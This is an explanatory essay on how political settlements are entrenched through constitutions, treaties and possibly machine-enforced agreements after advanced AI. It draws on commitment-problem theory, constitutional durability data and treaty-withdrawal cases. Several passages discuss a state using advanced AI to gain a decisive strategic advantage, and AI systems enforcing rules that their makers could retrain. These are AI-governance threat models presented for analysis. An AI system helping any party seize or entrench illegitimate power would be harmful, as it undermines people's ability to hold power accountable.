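# Machine-enforced agreements and the entrenchment of political settlements after advanced AI

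## What does it mean to entrench a settlement, and why do parties want to?

A political settlement is an arrangement of power, rights or resources that the main parties accept after a conflict or upheaval. Peace treaties and new constitutions are the usual forms. In Northern Ireland in 1998, for example, the largest unionist and nationalist parties accepted the Good Friday Agreement, under which they would govern together. Parties to such a deal generally try to make it hard to undo, because each can imagine the other later wanting to undo it. They write it into a constitution, ask foreign powers to guarantee it, or have a court defend it. All these measures depend on people, who can stop carrying them out.

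Researchers in AI governance now discuss another means of entrenchment, the machine-enforced agreement, whose terms AI systems or hardware would monitor and carry out without a new human decision. A simple case would be a chip that blocks any computation forbidden by treaty, even if its owner orders it. Whether such an agreement would hold better than a constitution or a treaty, how long it would hold, and who would lose by it depend on problems that political scientists and economists described decades before anyone proposed machine enforcement.

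### The basic terms

Settlements tend to come out of critical junctures, short periods in which choices are unusually open and their effects unusually lasting. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen 2007) describes a common view of institutional history as long periods of stability occasionally interrupted by brief phases of flux. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* (García-Montoya and Mahoney) gives interwar Europe as one example, where liberal parties had to choose a coalition partner and their choice strongly affected what followed. Whoever wins at such a juncture knows that it will end and that the next one may favour somebody else.

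Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than an ordinary rule. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, describe the aim as making political victories "stay won". Lawyers mostly study formal entrenchment, such as the supermajorities required to amend the US Constitution, but Levinson and Sachs point out that politicians get the same result by other means. For example, an ordinary act of Congress could repeal Social Security, the American public pension. It survives because the programme created and mobilised its own defenders, as President Franklin Roosevelt intended.

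A commitment is a promise backed by a change in one's own options. In *Institutional commitments and democracy*, Sánchez-Cuenca (1997) holds that one can make a commitment only by removing an option or attaching a penalty to it. Hernán Cortés removed an option when he sank his boats so that neither he nor his men could retreat from Mexico. A dieter who authorises his boss to cut his wages by 5% for every kilo he gains can still overeat, but he has attached a penalty to doing so. A commitment is credible if others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep it.

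Lock-in is a much stronger condition than entrenchment. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines an important feature of the long-term future as locked in at a certain time if it was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities remain afterwards. The paper's plainest example is human extinction. Social Security is well entrenched but not locked in, because nobody can say whether it will exist in five hundred years.

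### Reassuring a rival and binding a successor

Parties entrench settlements for two reasons that are easily confused. They may want to reassure a current rival that they will not go back on the deal, or to stop whoever governs next from undoing it.

Sánchez-Cuenca uses two invented governments to distinguish binding others from binding oneself. A devout government writes a ban on Sunday trading into the constitution. It had no wish to open the shops anyway, so the ban is meant to bind later governments. Another government writes in a ban on subsidies to public enterprises to bind itself, since it is the party most likely to give way. The managers of loss-making firms expect a rescue and will not economise until they believe that none can come.

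The two motives differ in how long they require a device to work. A device meant to reassure a rival needs to last only as long as the rival has something to fear. One meant to bind successors has no natural end date, and it constrains people who never agreed to it, which raises a question about the rights of later generations. A single clause can serve both purposes. For example, a guaranteed share of cabinet seats reassures a minority now and also constrains voters who are not yet born. A party that mainly wants to bind its successors has an incentive to describe such a clause as reassurance.

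### Why rivals fight over a deal that both prefer

Good intentions are not enough to reassure the other side, and Fearon (1995) explains why in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys things, so there is always some way to divide what the two sides are fighting over that would leave both better off than war. Fearon asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on one. One reason is that each side hides its true strength and resolve. The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal that all parties prefer to war fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it.

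In a simple example, two states share a province that yields 100 per decade, and both look two decades ahead. The rising state would have a 20% chance of winning a war today and an 80% chance in ten years. A war destroys a tenth of all future yield, and the winner takes the rest.

If they fight now, 180 of the 200 at stake survives. The declining state expects 80% of that, or 144, and the rising state expects the other 36. Suppose instead that the rising state promises to take only 20 in each decade, a fair share given its present strength. The declining state would then get 160 and the rising state 40, so both would do better than in a war.

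In the second decade, the rising state could fight over the remaining 100 and expect to get 80% of the 90 that would survive, or 72. It will therefore demand at least 72, even though it had promised to accept 20, and the declining state will end up with 28 at most. The declining state can foresee this, so it attacks at the start. It can expect 144 from attacking then, but would total only 128 from a settlement even if the rising state gave it the whole of the first decade's yield.

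| Outcome | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| The promise, if kept | 160 | 40 |
| War now | 144 | 36 |
| The most generous deal the rising state would actually keep | 128 | 72 |

Neither state in this account is mistaken or bloodthirsty, and Fearon stresses that they may understand each other's motives perfectly. The declining state fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, rather than a later attack.

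Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and the declining side could each secure by force, B the total value of everything they have to divide, and δ the weight they give to the next period relative to this one. Bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side measures how far power shifts in one period, and the right side is the surplus that the two states save by not fighting. A deal therefore fails when power shifts too far too quickly. In the example, with δ equal to 1, the shift is 72 − 36 = 36 and the surplus is 200 − 180 = 20, so the deal fails. If the rising state's chances had grown only to 40%, its threat in the second decade would have been worth 36 instead of 72, so the left side would be zero and a bargain would hold.

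Powell also shows that the same mechanism appears in models of coups, civil wars and transitions to democracy, wherever the parties cannot commit themselves to future divisions of the benefits. The analysis therefore covers a constitution between factions as well as a peace between countries. Powell compares the commitment they lack to binding arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute will avoid an expensive trial by using an arbitrator who gives each about the same odds as the trial would, but only if the loser cannot ignore the ruling.

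Fearon's main historical example, the outbreak of war in 1914, does not fit his model exactly. German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans as to endanger Austria-Hungary, but the promise would have been worthless, because a stronger Russia would have pushed anyway and Austria would have had to put up with it. Yet Fearon does not claim that this caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and the fear of decline mainly made them readier to gamble. Fearon also notes that a rising state can get around the problem by giving away some of the source of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let a rival make compensating gains. This makes the shift in power smaller, so the declining state does not need to trust the rising one as much.

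### When the promiser outgrows the penalty or changes its mind

Advanced AI could produce a larger shift in power than any in Fearon's cases. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a case in which the United States acquires powerful AI well before its rivals. Some writers think such a lead could give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could impose its will on all other actors and keep that position. Rivals who believed this might start a preventive war. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten its rivals' survival, and find two difficulties.

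What they call the power shift problem is an extreme form of the worked example. Parties usually back a promise with a penalty for breaking it, such as lost reputation, lost trade or forfeited money. But here the penalty must still deter the promiser after it has become far stronger. Other states punish a promise-breaker in their later dealings with it, which does little if it no longer needs them. A sum of money that looks enormous today may look trivial after rapid AI-driven growth. Making a large sacrifice up front to prove sincerity does not help either, because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from getting through the dangerous years without a war, so it would make the same sacrifice and wait.

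The type shift problem is that what a government wants can change. Fearon's deal fails even though his states always want the same things. In real governments, new people take office and those already there change their minds, perhaps most of all when overwhelming power comes within reach. Even an entirely sincere promise from this year's government is therefore weak evidence of what the government will want when it holds the advantage. To reassure a rival for twenty years, a government has to bind its successors, so the two aims of entrenchment overlap here.

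How much this matters depends on how likely the advantage is. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, puts the chance above 50% for a country that develops superintelligence alone, while Patell and Guest call it unclear whether such an advantage is possible. This doubt makes a rival easier to reassure. If it is unsure whether the advantage can exist, whether the United States will get it, or whether the United States would abuse it, it needs only enough reassurance to make war look like the worse bet, and only until the balance changes again. For the hardest case, Patell and Guest look to foreclosure guarantees, which are steps taken now that make the later action impossible or nearly so, rather than just discouraging it, so that the guarantee still holds if the promiser becomes more powerful.

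### Ropes, masts and third parties

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a party may want fewer options, because binding itself and giving up some freedom can strengthen its position in bargaining.

In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows both figures, so merely insisting on $16,000 won't work. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this, and must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

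The trick can fail in two ways. If the seller has made a similar bet on $19,000, there is no sale. The seller can also offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. A contract no longer holds someone to a promise once the person entitled to enforce it agrees to waive it, which is why Schelling suggests that bets with many people would be harder to undo.

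The buyer gains by binding himself in order to take more. The rising state in the worked example needed to commit to taking less, but it would have gained too, ending with 40 instead of 36.

The best-known image of self-binding comes from the *Odyssey*, where Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can safely hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. The political theorist Jon Elster built a theory of self-binding around the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), and many writers have seen constitutions the same way, as a people's protection against its own predictable lapses. Elster's later book, *Ulysses Unbound*, quotes Spinoza on the kings of Persia, who were worshipped as gods but could not repeal a law once it was established.

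By then Elster had come to doubt the comparison. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to that book, Elster (2000) credits the change to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who remarked that nobody in politics tries to bind himself, only others. Elster thinks this is too strong, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. Even Ulysses constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears. Unlike a person who binds himself, a majority that entrenches a rule mostly constrains its opponents and the people who come after it.

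A further difficulty is that a society, unlike Ulysses, has no mast to be tied to. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, quotes Thomas Hobbes as saying that whoever is bound only to himself is not bound, since he can release himself when he likes. The usual reply is that courts do the binding, but Levinson answers that this leaves open why people with armies should obey judges. Even Ulysses depended on his shipmates, and Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how they know whether to trust the Ulysses who gave the order or the one now demanding release. Whoever enforces a settlement, human or machine, will eventually face the same conflict between an authority's earlier and later instructions.

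### Three tests

These cases suggest three questions to ask about any device meant to hold a settlement in place: who detects a breach, who acts on it, and who can change the rule.

Ulysses does well on all three tests. The crew can see him struggling, they pull the ropes tighter when he does, and the wax keeps them from hearing a new order until the ship is past the danger. The house buyer's bet is public and the third party will gladly collect, but the third party can also cancel it, which makes it weak on the last test. A Russian promise to Austria in 1914 would have been hard to monitor. Worse, no one would have been strong enough to punish a breach, and Russia could have reinterpreted the promise whenever it liked.

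Constitutions and treaties lie somewhere between a physical restraint, like the rope, and a promise, like the Russian's. Sánchez-Cuenca argues that commitments based on rules are never fully credible, because rules don't physically restrain anyone and lapse once enough people stop believing in them. Machine enforcement is appealing because it might make a rule work more like a physical restraint. But Sánchez-Cuenca also writes that when an agent enforces a commitment, giving the agent more autonomy makes the commitment more credible but also makes the agent more likely to use its power against the party that granted it.

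## How do constitutions protect a settlement from change, and how well does it work?

A constitution protects a settlement mainly through its amendment rule, which sets out how the text can be changed. The harder the rule is to satisfy, the more a party can count on keeping what it won at the founding, even after it loses an election. Drafters can make amendment difficult in several ways, and many constitutions combine them.

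### From supermajorities to eternity clauses

Most constitutions can be amended only by a supermajority, a vote well above half. In Portugal, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of all members of parliament, under a rule that *The 2021 International Review of Constitutional Reform* reprints. Any group with just over a third of the seats can therefore block an amendment, but only as long as it keeps those seats. In Hungary in 2010, the Fidesz party and its ally won 68% of the seats with 53% of the vote, which allowed them to pass a new constitution the next year without votes from any other party.

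Some constitutions delay amendments so that winning one election is not enough to change them. In Norway, according to The Local, members of parliament can propose an amendment after one general election but can vote on it only after the next, so voters choose a new parliament in between. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) mentions a more drastic delay in Bolivia's 1828 constitution, which forbade any amendment for ten years. Bolivia replaced that constitution in 1831.

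A federal constitution can also require the consent of its member states. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of each house of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, so thirteen of the fifty states can stop it. Drafters seem to treat extra approving bodies and larger majorities as partial substitutes. Tsebelis, in *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, finds that 89% of countries that require only one body's approval set the threshold at two-thirds or more, compared with 52% of countries that require three bodies to agree.

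These rules govern how an amendment passes, and a large enough coalition can satisfy them. Some courts also review an amendment's content. In 1973 India's Supreme Court held, by seven judges to six, that Parliament could amend any article of the constitution but could not destroy its "basic structure". Three years later, during Indira Gandhi's emergency rule, Parliament passed an amendment declaring that no court could question a constitutional amendment. The court struck down this provision in 1980. Parliament cannot repeal the basic structure doctrine because it appears nowhere in the constitution's text, although a later bench of judges could abandon it.

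The strongest protection on paper is the eternity clause, a provision that the constitution forbids anyone to amend. Germany adopted the best-known one, Article 79(3), in 1949, after the Nazi dictatorship. It protects human dignity, democracy and the federal system, among other things. *Constitutional Narcissism on the Couch of Psychoanalysis* (Botelho, 2019) cites a survey in which the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai found unamendable provisions in 212 of 742 past and present constitutions.

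### Removing an eternity clause in two steps

Article 79(3) lists the principles that no amendment may touch, but it does not list itself. Read literally, it would allow two-thirds of both houses to repeal the clause and then, in a second amendment, abolish whatever it had protected. Most German constitutional lawyers reject this reading because it would make the clause pointless, and they hold that the clause is implicitly protected too. No German parliament has tried this two-step repeal.

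In 1989 Portugal changed a part of its constitution that was meant to be unamendable. The constitution, adopted in 1976 after a left-wing military revolution, aimed at a classless society and contained what Botelho calls the longest unamendable clause in the world. Among the principles the clause protected was collective ownership of the main means of production. By the late 1980s Portugal had joined the European Community, and its two largest parties wanted the state to be able to sell the firms it had nationalised. Together they had the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, and in a single revision they rewrote both the clause and the economic provisions it protected. Botelho notes that political institutions, scholars and judges raised no major objection.

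A drafter can try to close the gap by having the clause also forbid its own amendment. The philosopher Peter Suber offers this model in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*: "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended." Whether such a sentence can bind anyone depends on an older puzzle about amendment rules in general.

The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that an amendment rule cannot lawfully amend itself. Suber's *Self-Application* simplifies the argument roughly as follows. Suppose a constitution makes an amendment valid if and only if two-thirds of parliament approves it, and two-thirds of parliament then votes to raise the requirement to three-quarters. The new rule gets its validity from the old one but contradicts it, because the new rule implies that two-thirds is not enough. A valid deduction from consistent premises cannot contradict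 them, so Ross concluded that the old rule could not have authorised the new one.

Ross argued that the fault lies in deriving one norm from another that it contradicts, so it remains even if the old rule lapses when the new one takes effect and the two never apply at the same time. To solve this, he proposed that the written rule rests on an unwritten norm that parliament cannot amend. This norm requires people to obey the existing amending authority until that authority names a successor.

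Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, accepts that the contradiction is real but denies that it matters to law. In 47 of the 50 US states, people have used an amendment clause to change that same clause, and lawyers don't consider this controversial. Suber argues that what counts as law depends on what a society accepts as law, and societies have accepted self-amendment.

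If legal validity depends on social practice, as this view holds, an eternity clause, which declares a provision immutable, lasts only while people continue to honour it. Suber observes that courts typically approve changes to such rules anyway. Adding "nor this sentence" blocks the two-step route of repealing the clause and then amending what it protects, but people who no longer accept the clause do not need that route.

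### How long constitutions last

If acceptance matters more than wording, the historical record should be a better guide than the texts. Elkins and colleagues tried to identify every constitution of every independent state from 1789 to 2006. They found 792 constitutional systems, 192 of them still in force, and counted a constitution as ended once the state had replaced or formally suspended it. They then estimated the chance that a constitution survives to each age, with a method that accounts for those still in force.

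Half of the constitutions had ended within 18 years, and only 19% lasted 50. The average lifespan was 32 years in Western Europe and about 10 in Africa. It fell from 21 years before the end of the First World War to 12 afterwards. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by the same researchers, puts the median lifespan at 19 years. Constitutions last longer in democracies. The constitutional scholar Richard Albert told Leviton, in *Made to Be Broken*, that the average there is 43 years.

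These are lifespans of documents, and a settlement can last longer than its document or end sooner. The Dominican Republic's government remained authoritarian through 29 constitutions. In Chile, the constitution that General Pinochet's dictatorship introduced in 1980 survived the return to democracy, with large amendments.

Flexible constitutions have lasted longer than rigid ones. Elkins and colleagues used each constitution's amendment procedures to estimate how easy it was to amend. Constitutions one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for those one standard deviation harder. Constitutions also lasted longer when a court could review whether laws complied with them, which the researchers attribute to judges' ability to reinterpret an ageing text.

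Their explanation starts with a ruler who wants to do something the constitution forbids. The ruler can give up the idea, amend the constitution lawfully, or throw it out. A rigid amendment rule removes the second option. In the 1990s, presidents of Brazil and Argentina who wanted another term got amendments allowing it. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela faced hostile legislatures and had their constitutions replaced instead.

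A flexible constitution usually seems to keep most of its contents when it is amended, which matters to a party that wants to protect its share of a settlement. Across 92 features of the texts, constitutions before and after a year of amendments had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.53 for new constitutions and the ones they replaced. These are averages, so a party could still lose the one clause it cared about. The study's model controls for wealth, ethnic divisions, wars and coups, but some unmeasured quality of a country's politics might still produce both flexible rules and long-lived constitutions.

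### Does the amendment rule predict amendment?

Researchers disagree about whether these devices make amendment rarer, as intended. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Ginsburg and Melton (2014) tested this on about 790 current and former constitutions. No feature of the formal rule, such as the size of the majority or the number of bodies that must approve, had a statistically significant effect. Higher voting thresholds were even associated with slightly more amendments. The best predictor was how often the country had amended its previous constitution, which Ginsburg and Melton treat as a measure of "amendment culture", a shared attitude about whether amending is normal.

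*The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* reports an earlier ranking that placed the German and Japanese constitutions among the hardest in the world to amend. By Botelho's count, Germany has amended its constitution more than fifty times. Japan did not amend its constitution at all in the first seventy-five years.

However, a country that replaces its constitution often keeps the old amendment rule. When it does, the previous amendment rate partly reflects that rule, so the estimated effect of culture will include some of the rule's effect.

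Tsebelis disputes the finding using a different study design. He considers only the 103 countries that were democracies in 2013, combines all the hurdles in each amendment rule into one index of rigidity, and separates important amendments from trivial ones. He argues that a hard rule prevents amendments but an easy one only permits them, so rigid constitutions should all be amended rarely, while flexible ones should vary widely in how often they are amended.

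Tsebelis's results fit this. He estimates that a country with a score of 0.5, near the flexible end of the index, amends its constitution in about 37% of its democratic years, and a country with a score of 1.5 in about 7%. For important amendments, the figures are 18% and 3%. The ratings of importance are the least reliable part of the study, because they come from a survey of country experts and his own team filled in the ratings for countries where nobody replied.

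A party to a settlement can most safely assume that a hard rule reduces lawful change, especially change that would threaten the settlement, but tends to shorten the life of the constitution as a whole. Two failures show how people get around such a rule.

### The Articles of Confederation

The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, took effect in 1781 and were never amended. They declared the union perpetual and allowed changes only if Congress and all thirteen state legislatures agreed. Congress had no power to tax, and two attempts to give it an income from import duties failed because a single state held out, Rhode Island the first time and New York the second.

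In February 1787 Congress called a convention for the sole purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation, which could be amended only if every state agreed. The delegates met in Philadelphia and wrote a new constitution instead. It would take effect among the states that ratified it once nine had done so. Rhode Island had refused even to send delegates, and under the unanimity rule it could have blocked the new constitution by itself. James Madison defended the nine-state rule by arguing that one state should not decide the fate of the other twelve. He also suggested that the states had broken the Articles so often that they no longer bound anyone.

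Nobody enforced the unanimity rule, not even Congress, which sent the new text to the states and, after the ninth had ratified in 1788, set dates for the first elections. The new government began work in 1789 without North Carolina and Rhode Island. North Carolina joined that November. Rhode Island's convention ratified in May 1790, by 34 votes to 32, shortly after the US Senate had voted to ban trade with the state.

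Part of the old settlement survived. Under the Articles of Confederation each state had one vote in Congress, and the small states kept an equal vote in the new Senate. The new constitution also provides that no state can lose its equal vote without its own consent. The small states could insist on this because the convention needed their support, regardless of the old amendment rule.

### Honduras

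Honduras protected its presidential term limit with several layers of law, according to ConstitutionNet's *Honduras*, an analysis by the law professor David Landau. Article 239 of the 1982 constitution limited presidents to a single four-year term in their lifetime. Any official who tried to change this limit would lose office and could not return for ten years. Article 374 made the limit unamendable. It also made itself unamendable, so nobody could amend Article 374 first and then change the limit.

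President Manuel Zelaya took office in 2006 and soon began suggesting that an assembly write a new constitution. His opponents said that he wanted to stay in power, which he never admitted. Courts ruled that his planned non-binding vote on the idea was illegal, but he pressed on, and his supporters broke into a military base to get the ballots. Early on 28 June 2009, before the vote, military officers came to his residence and forced him onto a plane to Costa Rica. Congress then declared that he had lost the presidency by violating Article 239.

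The constitution gave Congress no power to remove a president. An analysis that Landau co-wrote for the country's truth commission concluded that Zelaya, the military and Congress had all violated the constitution. The term limit survived only because its defenders violated other constitutional provisions.

The term limit lasted six more years. In late 2012 Congress dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, again without legal power, after they struck down a police law that mattered to the ruling National Party. The new chamber then heard a challenge to the term limit. According to *Report on Term-Limits Part I*, the challenge came from a former president, Rafael Callejas, and fifteen members of Congress, almost all from the National Party.

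On 22 April 2015 the judges ruled unanimously for the challengers. They declared Articles 239 and 374 inapplicable without amending either. According to I-CONnect's *Marsteintredet on Honduras*, they reasoned that the ban on promoting re-election violated free speech and that the ban on re-election itself conflicted with international human rights. In 2017 President Juan Orlando Hernández of the National Party won a second term.

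Courts that review amendments usually do so to defend the original constitution. In 2010, for example, Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped a referendum that would have let President Álvaro Uribe seek a third straight term. The Honduran judges used similar reasoning against part of the original constitution, which explains the title of Landau, Dixon and Roznai (2019), *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution?*. Landau finds the ruling's legal analysis strikingly weak, and notes that many of those who had invoked Article 239 against Zelaya in 2009 wanted to be rid of it by 2015.

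A simpler rule has worked better in Mexico, where no president has served twice under the constitution of 1917, although no eternity clause protects this limit. Elkins and colleagues attribute this to Mexicans' widespread respect for their constitution. But respect alone does not answer Levinson's question of why people with armies should obey.

### Why constitutions hold when they do

A constitution usually has no outside enforcer, so it has to be a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps because breaking it would leave that party worse off.

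The standard historical example is England after the revolution of 1688. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist, summarises the analysis by the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast. Before 1688 English kings often changed or violated the terms of their loans, so lenders were wary and credit was expensive. Afterwards the Crown needed Parliament's consent to alter taxes or loan terms. It kept to this arrangement because Parliament had just helped to remove one king and could credibly threaten another, and because Parliament had committed itself to funding the government, so a monarch who cooperated had money to spend. Lenders became more willing to lend, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

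The essay uses this history to criticise another kind of constitution, the document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave. The document includes an instruction to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. But Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document and can rewrite it at will. The essay compares the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose tolerant policies did not bind his successors. The objection would apply equally to a machine-enforced settlement. Even an AI system that followed the text faithfully would give a rival little assurance if the other side could retrain it.

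Parliament was an organised body that could act against a king. Ordinary citizens, officials and soldiers find it harder to act together, a problem Weingast examined in later work. A ruler can usually crush one group that resists alone but not all of them together, so each group has to guess whether the others will resist too.

Suppose two groups would each lose 3 from a ruler's abuse, and a group loses 1 by resisting. If both resist, the ruler backs down and each group loses only 1. A group that resists alone still suffers the abuse, so it loses 4.

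| | The other group resists | The other group gives in |
|---|---|---|
| **A group that resists gets** | −1 | −4 |
| **A group that gives in gets** | −3 | −3 |

Both groups would prefer to resist together, but either will give in if it expects the other to. With these numbers, resisting is worthwhile for a group only if it thinks the chance that the other will join in is above one in three. Elkins and colleagues explain that a written constitution can raise that expectation by defining in advance which acts count as violations. If the constitution requires elections every four years, everyone can see when a ruler has cancelled one and knows that others can see it too. A ruler who expects the groups to resist together will not attempt a violation.

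The example leaves out a common tactic, which is to abuse one group and share the proceeds with the other. The favoured group then has to resist an act that benefits it. It may resist if it expects to be the next victim or values the other group's future help. When neither is true, a clear constitutional text will not help. Honduras in 2015 looks like such a case, because the ruling favoured the party in power and the people best placed to object had little reason to.

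Levinson argues that constitutional commitments strengthen with time, because people make plans and investments around existing institutions and politicians build careers in them. Replacing the institutions would then hurt even those who would have designed them differently. This may be one reason the risk of replacement seems to fall once a constitution is nearly fifty years old. It also means that a new settlement is weakest in the years after a war or revolution, when the parties most need reassurance.

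On any of these accounts, a constitution ultimately depends on enough people being willing to refuse orders that break it. James II lost his throne in 1688 partly because officers in his own army deserted to William of Orange, and later kings remembered this and were more careful. But people who can refuse such orders can also decide that the constitution itself no longer deserves their obedience. The members of the Confederation Congress did so when they arranged elections under a new constitution that their own rules did not permit. As long as humans carry out the orders, a party that wants its settlement to last cannot keep the first kind of refusal without risking the second. It might hope to avoid this problem by using automated soldiers and officials.

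## How do treaties bind states, and how do states leave them?

A ruler who breaks a constitution can expect some citizens, officials or soldiers to resist. Treaties have less of this protection, because each state's officials and soldiers generally obey their own state rather than the other party. States still make many treaties, and 500 entered into force in 2013 alone, according to Barbara Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016).

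### What holds a state to its word

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, itself a treaty, sets out the general rules about treaties. Under Article 26, every treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept". Article 27 adds that a state cannot use its internal law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, so a parliament that passes a statute contrary to a treaty puts the state in breach. However, a treaty is void if one state obtained it by using or threatening force in violation of the UN Charter.

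The Convention provides no police to enforce treaties, and states keep them largely because of what they expect to lose by breaking them. If one party stops performing, the other can stop too. This threat is a strong deterrent when each party has something the other wants, but a weak one in a human rights treaty, since no government can usefully respond to torture abroad by torturing its own citizens. Injured states can also retaliate outside the treaty, for example with trade sanctions, and a state with a reputation for breaking promises will get worse terms in later agreements.

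Domestic law helps bind a state to a treaty when the legislature has made the treaty part of national law and the courts apply it. But it may restrain a government from breaking a treaty more than from leaving one. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the law professor Laurence Helfer notes that the US Congress can put the country in breach by refusing to fund a treaty programme, whereas on the conventional view the president can withdraw from a treaty without asking Congress.

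### The lawful exits

A state that withdraws lawfully gives public notice and has no further obligations under the treaty once the notice takes effect, although it remains responsible for earlier violations. Helfer expects lawful withdrawal to damage a state's reputation less than secret cheating would, except when the state leaves something as large as a major international organisation.

Most treaties include terms for withdrawal. Where a treaty has none, the Vienna Convention presumes that no party may withdraw unilaterally unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state that withdraws under either exception must give twelve months' notice. The parties can also end a treaty at any time if they all agree. Otherwise, a state that wants to leave must usually show a material breach by another party, the impossibility of performing the treaty, or a fundamental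 change of circumstances.

The last ground, a fundamental change of circumstances, could excuse states from any treaty, because circumstances always change. Article 62 therefore limits it to changes that the parties did not foresee. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they have yet to perform. A state cannot invoke the article to leave a treaty that fixes a boundary, or when its own breach caused the change.

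The leading test of these rules arose from a 1977 treaty in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both then communist, agreed to build a joint system of dams, locks and power plants on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo on the Czechoslovak side and Nagymaros on the Hungarian side. The project became very unpopular in Hungary, which suspended work in 1989 and then abandoned Nagymaros. Czechoslovakia had nearly finished its part, so it decided to divert the river within its own territory, a plan called Variant C. On 19 May 1992 Hungary announced that the treaty would end in six days. That October Czechoslovakia dammed the river and began diverting 80 to 90% of the water, which it returned to the river downstream.

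The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) rejected every ground Hungary offered for terminating its 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia. Neither state had ratified the Vienna Convention when they signed the treaty, but the court treated the convention's rules on termination as in many respects a statement of customary law.

| Ground | What a state must show | Hungary's argument | The court's answer |
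|---|---|---|---|
| Material breach | Repudiation of the treaty, or violation of a provision essential to its purpose | Czechoslovakia had built Variant C | Building it was lawful, and the unlawful diversion came five months after Hungary's notice |
| Impossibility | Permanent loss of something indispensable to the treaty, through no breach of its own | A joint investment compatible with the environment no longer existed | The treaty let the parties readjust the project, and Hungary had itself failed to do most of its share |
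| Fundamental change of circumstances | An unforeseen change that removes an essential basis of consent and radically transforms the obligations | Communism had fallen, the dams looked less profitable, and environmental knowledge had advanced | The politics of 1977 were not an essential basis for building dams, the fall in profits was too small, and the parties had provided for new knowledge |

Hungary also argued that the treaty had ended because both states had by then broken it. The court agreed that both had broken it. It found that Variant C was out of proportion to Hungary's breach, so Czechoslovakia could not justify it as a lawful response. But the court held, by eleven votes to four, that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty. It told Hungary and Slovakia, which had inherited the project when Czechoslovakia split, to negotiate.

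On this reading, a state would find it hard to leave a settlement by arguing that advanced AI had transformed the world. If the settlement was about AI, the parties could hardly claim that they had not foreseen that change.

The ruling had much less effect on the river. Within a year, Slovakia asked the court for an additional judgment (1998). Hungary never built the Nagymaros dam, and Variant C is still operating. The treaty remained legally in force, but the court could not make either government carry out the original plan.

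### How often states leave

States withdraw from multilateral treaties more often than lawyers had long assumed. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, a state left a multilateral treaty every ten days on average.

The exits were concentrated in a few agreements. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5%, had lost a party this way. The share was higher for older treaties, at 14% for those from the first five years after the war. Many of the exits were also routine, as when a state left an old labour convention by ratifying an updated one. However, Helfer left out bilateral treaties, where withdrawals are much more common and one party's departure ends the agreement. Most of the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow were bilateral.

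Drafters generally plan for states to leave. Koremenos studied a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. In the chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, she reports that 70% have a withdrawal clause and 19% have an escape clause, which relieves a party of an obligation while it stays in the agreement. Many expire on a set date, including over 80% of the economic agreements. Only 13 agreements, about 6% of the sample, have none of these provisions. Just over half of the sample provides for monitoring. Nearly half of the economic and human rights agreements specify formal punishments. Far fewer security agreements do, although breaking a promise about weapons can do the most harm.

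A ban on withdrawal doesn't reliably stop states from leaving. The Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization around 1950, and Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although neither organisation's founding treaty provided for withdrawal. Helfer found that such states typically came back within a few years and let the organisation describe their absence as a pause.

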